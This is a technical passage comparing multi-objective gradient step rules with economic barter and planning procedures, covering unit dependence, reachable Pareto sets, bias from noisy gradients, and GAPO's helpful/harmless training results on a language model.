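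UPGrad also works better with flat candidates. Under steepest common ascent, the step can't be longer than the shortest gradient, so one nearly flat candidate nearly halts the optimizer. A zero gradient doesn't restrict the cone, and UPGrad averages it in as a zero. In the earlier example with a penalty that applies only above y = 3, steepest common ascent never leaves the start, while UPGrad moves down and raises u1 and u2. Quinton and Rey prove that for smooth, concave utilities, UPGrad's utility values converge to the Pareto front itself, as long as the weights on the gradients stay bounded and the front meets some standard conditions. They believe no earlier rule confined to the cone had such a proof.

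These rules also depend on units, but in the opposite direction from steepest common ascent. Tripling u2 triples its gradient and pulls the average towards it. The projected average then goes straight down from (0.5, 2) to (0.5, 0), and UPGrad ends at (0.43, 0). Quinton and Rey favour this response, arguing that a gradient should contribute to the step in proportion to its length, as in ordinary gradient descent. They call this property linearity under scaling. Of the eleven rules they compare, only UPGrad both has this property and always stays in the cone.

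### Rules that ignore the length of a gradient

Navon and colleagues treat each step as a bargain between the candidate utilities. Each candidate's payoff is its first-order gain, and the optimizer stays put if there is no agreement. They then apply John Nash's 1950s solution to bargaining problems, choosing the step of limited length that maximizes the product of the gains.

Nash derived the product from four axioms:

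- No other available deal is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- The order in which the parties are listed makes no difference.
- If the chosen deal is still available after other options disappear, it remains the choice.
- Multiplying one party's utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the deal.

Navon and colleagues find the first three natural for training a model on several tasks. They defend the fourth on practical grounds, because without it a single large gradient can easily dominate the step.

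To maximize the product is to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the gains. At the best step, d must point in the same direction as

g1/(g1·d) + … + gm/(gm·d).

The step rule divides each gradient by its own gain. Tripling u2 triples both its gradient and its gain, so the direction stays the same.

With two candidates, the step bisects the angle between their gradients. This is because the gradients' lengths don't matter, so we can set both to one, which makes the problem symmetric. In the two-point example, the optimizer therefore approaches both peaks at the same speed. The peaks start 2.5 and 2.06 away, and the difference of 0.44 stays constant until the optimizer reaches the segment at (0.22, 0). Tripling u2 doesn't change this end point.

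Two other rules also bisect the angle. The first, Oliveira and Takahashi's central direction, applies steepest common ascent to gradients scaled to length one. It lies as far as possible from the directions that harm some objective, so small errors in the gradients are less likely to push it out of the cone. The second rule scales each gradient to length one and adds them up. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as the one-step version of a method called DiBS.

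With more candidates, the three rules differ. Suppose the list contains u1 twice, perhaps because two advisers suggested the same utility. The central direction doesn't change, and neither does steepest common ascent, since a copy adds nothing to the hull. The Nash rule counts the logarithm of u1's gain twice and moves towards u1. The sum of unit gradients also moves towards u1, and it leaves the cone when the angle between the gradients is more than 120 degrees, because it then harms u2. Rules based on the average are just as sensitive. The copy moves the end point of the projected average from (0.03, 0) to (−0.23, 0). A designer who uses one of these rules has to decide what counts as a separate candidate.

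The full version of DiBS multiplies each unit gradient by the distance to that candidate's own peak. In the two-point example, this restores the original gradients, so the optimizer ends at the midpoint whatever the units. But it breaks unanimity, because u2 falls from about −0.47 to −0.5 on the final approach.

Murthy and colleagues want the result to stay the same under any increasing transformation of a utility, not just a change of units. For example, replacing u2 by its exponential stretches some differences and shrinks others but keeps every ranking of options. DiBS meets this requirement. Murthy and colleagues object that Nash's solution does not, which is true for a bargain over whole outcomes but not for a single short step. There, the transformation only multiplies the gradient by a positive number (provided its slope is positive), which doesn't change the exact Nash step. They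 also report that existing methods lose performance under such transformations in practice. For the Nash rule, the most likely cause is numerical, since Navon and colleagues compute the step only approximately.

With the weights that Navon and colleagues use, the squared length of the exact step always equals the number of candidates, so the step does not get shorter near the Pareto set. Hu and colleagues found that training became much more stable when they rescaled the weights to sum to one.

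Logarithms also appear if the optimizer transforms the losses before combining them. *SIMS* (2026) proves that the transformation must be logarithmic if a change of units is to add only a constant to the combined objective. For example, ln(3L) = ln 3 + ln L, so tripling a loss L has no effect on which option is best. The zero point now matters, though, because adding 5 to a loss changes the comparison between its logarithms. The Nash rule also has a zero point, which is staying put, but there the added constant cancels because a gain is a difference between two values.

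### Comparing the rules

The end points from (0.5, 2) are as follows.

| Step rule | End point | End point with u2 tripled | Implied weight on u2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest common ascent | (0.50, 0) | (−0.40, 0) | 0.75, 0.30 |
| Projected average | (0.03, 0) | (0.50, 0) | 0.51, 0.75 |
| UPGrad | (0.12, 0) | (0.43, 0) | 0.56, 0.72 |
| Nash, central direction or sum of unit gradients | (0.22, 0) | (0.22, 0) | 0.61, 0.61 |

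The weights in the last column are in the original units.

Hu and colleagues' framework explains why the shifts go in opposite directions. They let S be a power mean, which raises each gain to a power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the Nash rule. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives a version of the FairGrad rule. As p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the smallest gain, which gives steepest common ascent. The lower p is, the more weight the rule gives to the candidate that gains least.

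Tripling u2 multiplies its term in the power mean by 3 to the power p, which increases u2's influence on the step if p is positive and reduces it if p is negative. The factor disappears only at p = 0, so the Nash rule is the only one in this family that does not depend on units. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off candidate more than the Nash rule does therefore needs a common scale.

Whether a step rule should use the length of each candidate's gradient depends on what the utilities measure. If two candidates both measure expected deaths, a long gradient means that a small step can change expected deaths a lot, and a rule that ignores length discards that information. If the candidates are rival guesses at what somebody values, each with an arbitrary scale, the length may mean nothing. Quinton and Rey's linearity suits the first case, and Nash's fourth axiom suits the second. The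 unanimity rule works in both because it uses only the sign of each gain, but the designer must decide which case applies when choosing a rule for picking a step within the cone.

Some rules fall between maximizing the average gain and maximizing the smallest gain, and they don't guarantee that every candidate gains. CAGrad, by Liu and colleagues (2021), considers only steps within a set distance of the average gradient and picks the one whose smallest gain is largest. If that distance is less than the length of the average gradient, some candidates can lose. Capped MGDA, by Hu and colleagues, maximizes the average of the worst few gains, which limits the weight on any one gradient. They designed it to withstand attacks. If a malicious participant submits the reverse of someone else's gradient, steepest common ascent puts nearly half the weight on each of the two, and the step shrinks to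 almost nothing. The cap keeps the optimizer moving, but the step can harm the candidates whose weight has reached the limit.

### Coordinates

Which direction is steepest also depends on how we measure the length of a step. In the two-point example, we could describe each position by x − y and y instead of x and y. The points, the utilities and the cone stay the same, but a step of one unit down now has length 1.41 instead of 1, because it changes both numbers. A step of one unit down and one to the left now has length 1 instead of 1.41.

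Steepest common ascent now moves left as well as down. In the original coordinates, it goes from (0.5, 2) to about (0.29, 1.42), then straight down to (0.29, 0). The end point has moved by 0.21, even though the utilities and their units are unchanged.

*Iteration-complexity and asymptotic analysis of steepest descent method for multiobjective optimization* (2019) defines the step rule on curved spaces, which makes its dependence on the metric explicit. A metric is a way to measure short steps at each point, and the optimizer needs one before it can compute the gradients it combines. The usual distance on a flat space is also a choice, though this is easy to overlook.

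The Nash rule and the other rules in the table depend on coordinates in the same way, since they all use the lengths of gradients or the angles between them. Rotating the axes or stretching them all equally doesn't move the end point, but most other changes can. Neural network parameters often have no natural choice of coordinates. In a network with ReLU activation, for example, we can multiply all the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer by 10 and divide the weights that lead out of it by 10. The network will compute the same function, but its gradients will be different, and so will the next step.

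Newton-type methods measure a step by the curvature of the utilities instead of by its length, so linear changes of coordinates such as the one above do not affect them. In their standard form, they still maximize the smallest gain in raw units, so tripling u2 affects them too.

### Adding an explicit criterion

The rules so far choose an end point only as a by-product of choosing steps. A designer who cares about the end point can instead state a criterion F and let it guide the choice. The Pareto navigation method of Ye and Liu does this by picking, at each point, the step d closest to the gradient of F, subject to

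gi·d ≥ φ for every candidate i.

The floor φ is proportional to the squared stationarity gap. While φ is positive, every candidate utility must gain, and the optimizer uses F only to select among the steps that meet this requirement. Once the squared gap falls below a tolerance, Ye and Liu remove the floor, and the optimizer follows F alone.

The method departs from unanimity in that last phase. Suppose that F prefers points close to (−0.5, 0). From (0.5, 2), the optimizer moves straight toward (−0.5, 0) until u2 is about to fall, at (−0.2, 0.6). If every step to the end had to raise every candidate utility, with a floor close to zero, the optimizer would finish near (−0.34, 0). Pareto navigation instead continues to (−0.5, 0), and u2 drops from about −0.9 to −1.125 along the way, still well above its starting value of −2.125. Ye and Liu guarantee that the optimizer stays at points at least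 as good for every candidate as some nearly stationary point, which need not be the one it reached first.

The ranked method of Varam and AlHajri solves almost the same problem, using one of the candidates as the criterion. It first scales the gradients to similar lengths so that a single number between 0 and 1 can set how much progress each of the other candidates must make, whatever that candidate's units.

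Tang and Lu (2026) point out in *ParetoM3* that Pareto navigation does not guarantee the best value of the criterion. Their method drops the requirement that each step help every candidate and instead penalizes points away from the Pareto set. The penalty at a point is the largest gain that a single move of any length could give every candidate at once. It is zero exactly at the weakly Pareto-optimal points, and it is 2 at (0.5, 2) in the two-point example. The method minimizes a preference function, which scores how undesirable each point is, plus a large multiple of the penalty.

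Finding the best point of a Pareto set is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Tang and Lu prove the weaker result that, under a condition on how the weighted losses grow near their minima, the algorithm reaches a point that is approximately stationary for the combined problem and, if the penalty is large enough, also approximately weakly Pareto optimal. In the two-point example, with a preference for points close to (−0.5, 0), the minimum of the combined problem is exactly (−0.5, 0).

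If a fixed criterion does not depend on units or coordinates, the best point of the Pareto set by that criterion does not depend on them either, although the route to it may. The total u1 + u2 does depend on units. It is highest at (0, 0), but tripling u2 moves the highest total to (0.5, 0).

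## How the starting point limits what can be reached

A criterion such as the total u1 + u2 can select only from points the optimizer can reach. Under the unanimity rule, the optimizer can finish only at Pareto-optimal points where every candidate utility is at least its starting value. These points form the reachable set. From (0.5, 0.5), for example, the optimizer cannot reach (0, 0), where the total is highest, because u2 would have to fall from −0.25 to −0.5.

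### The reachable part of the segment

In the two-point example, "at least as good" means "at least as close to the peak". If the start is at distance r1 from (−1, 0) and r2 from (1, 0), a point (x, 0) on the segment is reachable when

1 + x ≤ r1 and 1 − x ≤ r2.

So x must lie between 1 − r2 and r1 − 1, and also between −1 and 1.

| Start | r1 | r2 | Reachable values of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 2.50 | 2.06 | −1 to 1 |
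| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 only |

From (0.5, 2), the whole segment qualifies because both distances are greater than its length of 2. From (0.5, 0.5), only about 14 per cent of it qualifies. If the optimizer starts on the segment, it stays where it is because that point is already Pareto optimal.

If neither distance is greater than 2, the length of the reachable stretch is r1 + r2 − 2. The smallest possible sum of the two distances is 2, so when the start leaves little room for improvement, the optimizer has only a short stretch of possible endpoints.

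The reachable set shrinks as the optimizer moves, because each accepted move raises the lower limit on every utility. For example, the move from (0.5, 2) to (0, 1) cuts the reachable range of x from the whole segment to between −0.41 and 0.41. This rules out the point (0.5, 0), where steepest common ascent would have stopped.

Adding a candidate can shrink the set too. The third peak at (0.5, 4) reduced it to the start alone.

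### Paths to the ends

The two inequalities show which end points would pass if proposed as a single jump. An optimizer that takes short steps also needs a path to that point along which no utility falls.

From (0.5, 0.5), the path to the right-hand end, at (0.58, 0) on the segment, follows the circle of radius 1.58 around (−1, 0). The distance to that peak doesn't change, so u1 stays at −1.25, while u2 rises from −0.25 to about −0.09 because the optimizer moves closer to (1, 0). The path to the left-hand end, at (0.29, 0), follows the circle of radius 0.71 around (1, 0). Along this path, u2 stays at −0.25 and u1 rises from −1.25 to about −0.84.

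To reach a point in between, the optimizer can follow one of the circles until it is directly above the point and then go straight down, which raises both utilities. The same method works from (0.5, 2). To reach the peak at (−1, 0), for instance, the optimizer follows the circle around (1, 0) to (−1, 0.5) and then goes straight down.

Sliding along a circle satisfies only the weak form of the unanimity rule, because one utility stays constant. Under the strict form, the optimizer has to stay slightly inside the circle. From (0.5, 0.5), it can finish arbitrarily close to either end of the range but cannot reach it.

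The start fixes the range, and the step rule picks a point within it. Moving the start from (0.5, 2) to (0.5, 0.5) brings the rules much closer together:

| Step rule | x at the end, from (0.5, 2) | x at the end, from (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest common ascent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Steepest common ascent, u2 tripled | −0.40 | 0.42 |
| Nash | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| UPGrad | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Projected average | 0.03 | 0.29 |

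When the optimizer begins at the far start, tripling u2 moves the end point of steepest common ascent by 0.9, compared with only 0.08 from the near start. An arbitrary choice of units therefore matters less when the start is already close to the Pareto set. Even from the near start, though, a rule can end at the edge of the reachable range. At (0.5, 0.5) the average gradient no longer raises u2, so the projected average follows the circle around (1, 0) all the way down, and u2 gains nothing.

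### Barter

Economists have studied this process as a theory of trade for much longer than computer scientists have studied it. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth asked in which directions two traders would consent to move together. Economists usually draw the possible trades as a box in which each point is one way to divide fixed amounts of two goods between the traders. Two indifference curves run through the starting point, each joining the divisions that one trader likes equally well. Neither trader is worse off in the lens-shaped region between the curves, which is like the region inside both circles through (0.5, 0.5). The Pareto-optimal divisions form a line called the contract curve, and the traders can end up only on the part of it inside the lens.

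Negishi (1962), in *Stability of a Competitive Economy*, gives the general rule for what Hirofumi Uzawa named the Edgeworth process. Trade takes place if and only if some exchange at current prices would benefit at least one trader and harm none. This is the weak form of the unanimity rule with the added restriction that each trader must give up and receive goods of equal value at current prices. Meanwhile, prices rise for goods in short supply and fall for goods in surplus. In the early 1960s, Uzawa and Frank Hahn worked out conditions under which such a process settles at a Pareto optimum.

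In Léon Walras's older theory of markets, an imaginary auctioneer adjusts prices, and nobody trades until supply equals demand for every good. Uzawa (1962), in *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process*, contrasts this with barter. Walras's outcome depends only on what the traders hold at the beginning, whereas the outcome of barter also depends on the sequence of exchanges, because each exchange changes the traders' holdings and therefore which exchanges they will accept next.

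*Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (Dognini, 2025) gives an example with two traders. Trader 1 has 3.6 units of good A and 0.4 of good B, and trader 2 has the reverse. Each trader's utility is the amount of A multiplied by the amount of B, so both start at 1.44. At a Pareto optimum, each trader holds equal amounts of the two goods, and needs at least 1.2 units of each to be no worse off than at the start. There are 4 units of each good in total, so trader 1 can end with anything from 1.2 to 2.8 units of each.

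If the traders keep trading at each price until one of them wants to stop, the end point depends on which prices come up.

| Price of A in units of B | Trader 1 ends with | Trader 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 2 of each | 2 of each |
| 0.5, then 1 | 1.65 of each | 2.35 of each |
| 2, then 1 | 2.35 of each | 1.65 of each |

Both traders gain from every exchange in the table. In the middle row, trader 1 sells 1.4 units of A for 0.7 of B at the low price, which raises trader 1's utility to 2.42 and trader 2's to 5.22. After that, trader 1's final amount of each good can only be between 1.56 and 1.72. The even division can no longer be reached, because trader 2 would have to give up part of a gain already made.

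If the traders had stopped halfway through that first exchange, trader 1's range would have been 1.47 to 2.11, and the even division would still have been possible. Long steps narrow the range faster than short ones, even when everybody gains from them.

A theory of barter therefore needs a rule for which exchange happens next, just as an optimizer needs a step rule. In Uzawa's example of an Edgeworth process, as Negishi presents it, the traders move towards the division of goods that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, subject to current prices and to nobody losing. Negishi interprets the weights as bargaining power. Kenneth Arrow and Hahn were less sure that any such rule could be justified. They wrote in 1971 that many exchanges are usually possible and that "it is not clear what simple rule of choice is appropriate."

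Dognini addresses this by simulating the two traders above with random exchanges. At each stage, an acceptable price is drawn at random, and the traders go a random part of the way towards the holdings they want at that price. The end points spread out along the contract curve. When slow trading is allowed, they cluster around the even division. When the traders nearly always trade as far as they can at each price, the distribution has two peaks, one on each side of the even division, which is still the average outcome but no longer the most likely. The shrinking range probably explains the two peaks, because a large first exchange at a lopsided price commits the traders to one side.

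### A procedure with adjustable shares

Nobody controls the end point when prices are random, but in a planning procedure from 1969, a planner can control it by setting shares in advance. Edmond Malinvaud devised the procedure independently of Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin, and economists call it the MDP procedure after all three. It determines how much to spend on a public good, such as street lighting, that everybody uses at once.

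Sato (2015), in *The MDP Procedure for Public Goods and Local Strategy Proofness*, sets out the equations. Let x be the amount of the public good and yi the amount of a private good, which we can think of as money, that person i has. At each moment, person i reports πi, the most money that i would give up for one more unit of the public good. If one more unit costs γ, the procedure changes x at the rate

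dx/dt = π1 + … + πn − γ,

and changes each person's money at the rate

dyi/dt = −πi(dx/dt) + δi(dx/dt)².

The shares δ1, …, δn are non-negative and sum to one. While x is rising, each person pays what the increase is worth to them and receives a share of the surplus. In money terms, person i therefore gains at the rate δi(dx/dt)², which is never negative. The procedure stops when the reported values add up to the cost, and the result is Pareto optimal.

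Suppose that at the start one more unit of lighting is worth 30 to one resident and 50 to another, and costs 60. The amount x then grows at a rate of 20. The residents pay 600 and 1,000 per unit of time, the lighting costs 1,200, and the remaining 400 goes back to them according to their shares. If each resident's valuation falls by 1 for every unit built, the procedure stops at 10 units, with a total surplus of 100. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give the residents gains of 70 and 30. Shares of 1 and 0 give all 100 to the first resident and leave the second as well off as before.

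In this simple case, a resident's valuation of lighting doesn't depend on how much money that resident has, and the planner can produce any division of the surplus by choosing the shares. When the valuation does depend on money, the shares also affect how much lighting the procedure provides, and it is less obvious that they can still produce every outcome.

A procedure is neutral if, for every start and every Pareto optimum that is at least as good as the start for everybody, some choice of shares leads from the start to that optimum. *Neutrality of planning procedures in an economy with public goods* (Champsaur, 1976) introduced the idea. Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin had required every share to be positive, but Champsaur allowed shares of zero, which the procedure needs to reach outcomes where somebody gains nothing. According to Sato, Champsaur also assumed that the utilities are concave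 and that each choice of shares gives only one path. *Neutrality of planning procedures* (Cornet, 1983) dropped both assumptions.

Even with neutrality, Sato notes, the planner can guide the outcome through the shares but cannot predetermine it. To find the shares that lead to a particular end point, the planner would need to know everybody's utility beforehand, and the procedure exists because the planner lacks that knowledge.

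People may also have reason to lie about their valuations. In 1981, Fujigaki and Sato designed a version in which each person does best by reporting honestly at every moment, whatever the others report, but it works only if everyone's share is 1/n. The planner then can't steer the outcome by varying the shares, so this version is not neutral.

Sato later required only that the sum of the reports be correct, even if individual reports are false, which allows the shares to vary again. In the lighting example with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, residents who each maximize their immediate gain report 38 and 42 at the start instead of 30 and 50. The sum is still 80, so the amount of lighting is right. But the first resident overpays and the second underpays, and the final gains are 30 and 70 instead of 70 and 30. The planner can still reach every division if he or she knows that the residents will misreport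 in this way. Misreporting isn't a problem when the candidate utilities are functions inside a computer, because no one has an incentive to misreport.

### When shares can reach every point

Similarly, in the two-point example, the optimizer can choose a step at each moment that divides the first-order gain between u1 and u2 in a fixed proportion. An even split gives the same result as steepest common ascent in the original units. The end points from (0.5, 0.5) are as follows.

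| Share of the gain that goes to u1 | x at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.58 |

With a share of 1, u2 stays constant and the optimizer follows the circle to the left-hand end. With a share of 0, it follows the other circle. Between these values, the end point moves continuously as the share changes, so it covers the whole range, and each point in the range corresponds to exactly one share. Tripling u2 changes the share that leads to a given end point, but not the range of end points.

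Some adjustable rules are less flexible. Changing the units of u2 also steers steepest common ascent, and from (0.5, 0.5) it can bring the end point as close as we like to any point in the range. But from (0.5, 2) it misses both ends of the segment, although the whole segment is reachable. Even with the units most favorable to u1, u2 gains about 0.84 on the way, and the optimizer can't reverse that gain.

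Cornet's 1983 theorem rules out this sort of accident by assumption. Cassese and Pin (2024), in *Decentralized pure exchange processes on networks*, list the six conditions it needs, which in plain terms are:

- The equations of motion are continuous, and their values stay within a closed and bounded set.
- The utilities are continuous, and the options at least as good as the start form a closed and bounded set.
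- The path never leaves the set of feasible options.
- No utility falls along the path.
- The path leads to the Pareto set, whatever the shares.
- Anybody with a share of zero ends with the same utility as at the start.

Steepest common ascent with adjustable units violates the last condition when it starts from (0.5, 2), because u2 increases even when it has no influence on the step.

Accessibility is a weaker property than neutrality. A Pareto optimum is accessible from a start if some path leads to it without lowering any utility, whether or not a single procedure with adjustable shares would find it. In *Accessibility of Pareto Optima*, Cornet (2026) gives sufficient conditions for every Pareto optimum that nobody ranks below the start to be accessible. His framework covers barter, the MDP procedure and other planning procedures. For barter at common prices, Dognini describes the assumptions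 in the 2024 version as standard.

Such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so processes that violate them may still reach every point, though some do not. In the earlier sine example, short steps can't leave x = 0, so no Pareto optimum is accessible from there. The three traders who needed a three-way exchange were stuck because they could trade only in pairs.

Indivisible goods also cause trouble, because they can't be traded in small steps. *On the convergence of swap dynamics to Pareto optimal matchings* (2024) studies markets in which people swap houses or partners, and every swap must benefit everyone involved. Even deciding whether some sequence of swaps leads to a stable Pareto-optimal matching is computationally intractable in general. In housing markets, convergence is guaranteed if preferences are single-peaked, which roughly means that the options lie along a line and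 people like them less the further they are from a favorite. The paper proves that single-peaked preferences don't guarantee convergence in marriage and roommate markets, but that it is guaranteed if people and their preferences can be represented by positions and distances on a line.

### Trading on a network

In a large market, who trades with whom could play the same role as the planner's shares. Cassese and Pin study barter between traders on a network, where each link's weight is the fraction of all trading opportunities that go to that pair. Linked pairs trade continuously in tiny amounts, and both partners always gain the same amount of utility.

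To find the exchange, let μ1 and μ2 be the gradients of the partners' utilities with respect to their own holdings. Trader 1's holdings change in the direction

f = μ1 − [μ1·(μ1 + μ2) / |μ1 + μ2|²](μ1 + μ2),

and trader 2's change by −f. This is the part of μ1 at right angles to μ1 + μ2. Since (μ1 + μ2)·f is zero, trader 1's gain μ1·f equals trader 2's gain −μ2·f. For Dognini's two traders, the gradients are (0.4, 3.6) and (3.6, 0.4), and f is (−1.6, 1.6). They swap A for B one for one and end at the even division.

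The split depends on the units of utility, as Cassese and Pin acknowledge. Tripling trader 2's utility doesn't change trader 2's preferences, but trader 1 then ends with 2.33 of each good instead of 2.

Cassese and Pin state that, with the starting holdings fixed, each connected network leads to a different end point. They also use Cornet's 1983 theorem to argue that every Pareto optimum has a network that leads to it. Together, these claims would mean that one could select any Pareto optimum by choosing the one network that leads to it.

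Both claims are too strong. Two traders have only one possible network, and it always takes Dognini's pair to the even division, although trader 1 could end with anything from 1.2 to 2.8 of each good. Adding traders doesn't remove the limit. Every exchange gives a trader's partner as much as it gives the trader, so nobody can receive more than half of the total gain. Cornet's theorem applies to weights on individuals, which a planner can concentrate on one person, whereas the weights in a network apply to pairs.

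The map from networks to final holdings can't be one-to-one with four or more traders, because the networks vary in more dimensions than the Pareto set has. Four traders have six links, and five of the weights can vary freely, but the Pareto set has only three dimensions. With three traders the dimensions match, but the map can still fail to be one-to-one. If traders 2 and 3 are identical and equally linked to trader 1, they never have a reason to trade with each other, so the weight on the link between them affects only the speed of the process. The proof treats the network as part of the system's state and shows that different states never merge, which still allows two final states to have the same holdings but different networks.

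Cassese and Pin's simulations, which don't depend on these theorems, covered 61,367 arrangements of three to seven traders. All the traders had the same utility function, and each began with either one unit of the first good and two of the second or the reverse. Traders gained more if their links carried more weight, if they lay on more of the shortest routes between others, or if they held the scarcer good. In a star-shaped network, where everyone else trades only with a central trader, that trader took half of the total gain. Final utilities were more unequal when link weights were more unequal. Total gains were lower when traders were linked mainly to others with the same goods.

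In those runs, no trader started much richer than another. Further simulations let starting holdings vary widely and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everybody has the same amount. A rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient of starting holdings was associated with a rise of about 0.095 in the Gini coefficient of final utilities. The same rise in the inequality of link weights was associated with a rise of only 0.005 in the inequality of final utilities when richer traders were also better connected, and with a fall of less than 0.001 when the poorest trader was among the best connected. In one example with three traders, the richest trader's final utility was between 3.315 and 3.330 across all possible networks.

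## What happens in trained models, where gradients are noisy

So far we have assumed that the optimizer uses exact gradients. In neural network training, computing an exact gradient takes a pass through all the training data, so optimizers usually estimate each gradient from a small random sample, or batch. The estimates are right on average, but each one is somewhat off, so a step that raises every candidate utility on one batch may lower some of them on the full data.

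### Noise can move the stopping point

Suppose the optimizer in the two-point example is at (0.5, 0), where the true gradients are (−1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) and steepest common ascent should stop. Suppose also that each batch adds 1 or −1 to the vertical coordinate of each gradient, independently and with equal probability, so that four kinds of batch are equally likely.

| Estimate of g1 | Estimate of g2 | Step | True gain in u1 | True gain in u2 |
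|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1.5, −1) | (0.5, 1) | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| (−1.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.375 | −0.125 |

The gains in the table are first-order gains. Every step raises both utilities under the gradients estimated from its own batch, but no step raises both under the true gradients, and half of the steps lower u2.

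The errors in the gradients average to zero, but they still bias the step, which averages (−0.125, 0) and so points left along the segment. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen et al., 2022) traces this bias to the formula for the weights. The weights depend nonlinearly on the same noisy gradients they multiply, so averaging the step over batches does not give the true step.

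At any point (x, 0) of the segment, this noise produces an average horizontal step of −x/4, toward the midpoint, (0, 0). With very short steps, the optimizer would reach the segment and then move slowly along it to the midpoint. Moving there from (0.5, 0) would lower u2 from −0.125 to −0.5.

The optimizer drifts to the midpoint only because the two gradients are equally noisy. If the noise is small but unequal, it drifts to the point where the implied weights are inversely proportional to the variances of the noise. For example, if the errors in g1 are twice as large as those in g2, the weights are 0.2 on g1 and 0.8 on g2, and the drift ends near (0.6, 0). A candidate with poorer data therefore gets less weight, although nobody chose this. The drift is slow when the noise is small, and many training runs would end before it mattered.

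### Correcting the bias

The simplest remedy is to use larger batches as training goes on. The stochastic multi-gradient method (SMG), which Liu and Vicente published in 2021, relies on this, but each step takes more computation as the batches grow.

Fernnado and colleagues' 2022 method, MoCo, keeps the batch size fixed and smooths the gradients over time. For each objective it stores a running estimate y and updates it with each new batch gradient h:

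y ← y + β(h − y).

If β is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the newest gradient. MoCo computes both the weights and the step from these running estimates. It also changes the weights gradually, with a small penalty that keeps the best set of weights unique. As long as the model changes slowly compared with the estimates, they approach the true gradients and the bias fades. Fernando and colleagues proved that MoCo converges to a Pareto stationary point for smooth objectives, convex or not. In their two-objective test with artificial noise, MoCo reached the Pareto front from all three starting points, while SMG, PCGrad and CAGrad each missed it from at least one.

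Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, examine when a small error in the gradients causes a large error in the step. With gradients (1, 0.01) and (1, 0), the step is the shortest vector in their hull, (1, 0). Lowering the first coordinate of the first gradient by 0.0001 changes the step to about (0.9999, 0.01). The step has changed by about 0.01, a hundred times as much as the gradient. Huang and Chen prove that when the gradients are well separated, the error in the step is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the gradients. In general, it can grow as fast as the square root of that error, but no faster.

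Their method, MoRe, measures the separation on each batch. If it is above a threshold, the method uses the shortest vector as usual. Otherwise it uses fixed weights chosen in advance, which also saves computation. Switching to fixed weights is nearly harmless with two objectives, because the gradients are close together only when they almost agree. It can be riskier with more objectives. For example, four gradients in a plane always fail the separation test, so the method would use its fixed weights at every step, even when that lowers some objective. Huang and Chen bound how far the average step strays from true common ascent, but only for two objectives.

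Huang and Chen also prove that the squared stationarity gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The earlier bound for SMG was about 1/T^(1/4). Both of their results require batches that grow with the number of steps, so T steps use on the order of T² samples. In their own comparison, two earlier methods with fixed batch sizes do as well or better per sample.

The 1/T result holds for any threshold, even one so high that MoRe always uses its fixed weights and never searches for a common direction. So a proof that a noisy method reaches a stationary point is no evidence that every objective rises along the way.

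### GAPO and the plain MGDA baseline

Papers that apply these methods to language models tend to claim that training converges to a stationary point, that every objective improves, and that the final balance is good. Each claim needs different evidence. The convergence claim relies on a theorem whose assumptions may not hold in the training run. Checking for improvement requires comparing the final model's scores with the starting model's. Judging the balance requires a standard other than the unanimity rule.

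In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to be both helpful and harmless. Two reward models, networks trained on human judgments, scored its responses on these qualities. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training data was PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 83,000 human preferences between pairs of responses. The mean scores on the dataset's test prompts were as follows.

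| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
| Safe RLHF (maximizes helpfulness under a safety limit) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| Plain MGDA (steepest common ascent) | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 |

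Plain MGDA raised both scores above the starting model's, by 5.01 and 4.16, which is fairly close to the equal gains that steepest common ascent is meant to produce. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a second dataset not used in training, helpfulness also rose from 5.75 to 10.90 and harmlessness from 5.25 to 8.22.

GAPO with p = 1 scored higher than plain MGDA on both objectives, so plain MGDA did not end at a Pareto optimum. Training stopped after two passes through the data, whether or not a direction that improved both objectives remained.

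GAPO divides each gradient by its length to the power p before looking for the shortest vector. With p = 1 this gives the central direction described earlier, and with p = 2 each objective's gain is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. Changing p from 1 to 2 raised helpfulness by 0.19 and lowered harmlessness by 1.11, so a setting the designers picked by hand affected where the run ended. The average of the two scores is higher with p = 1, but comparing averages is only meaningful if a point on one reward model's scale is worth a point on the other's. The average is also higher after training for harmlessness alone than for the starting model, even though helpfulness fell by 9.54.

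The convergence proof assumes exact gradients for the whole network, but Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients to save memory. A direction that helps both objectives in the last layer may still harm one of them overall.

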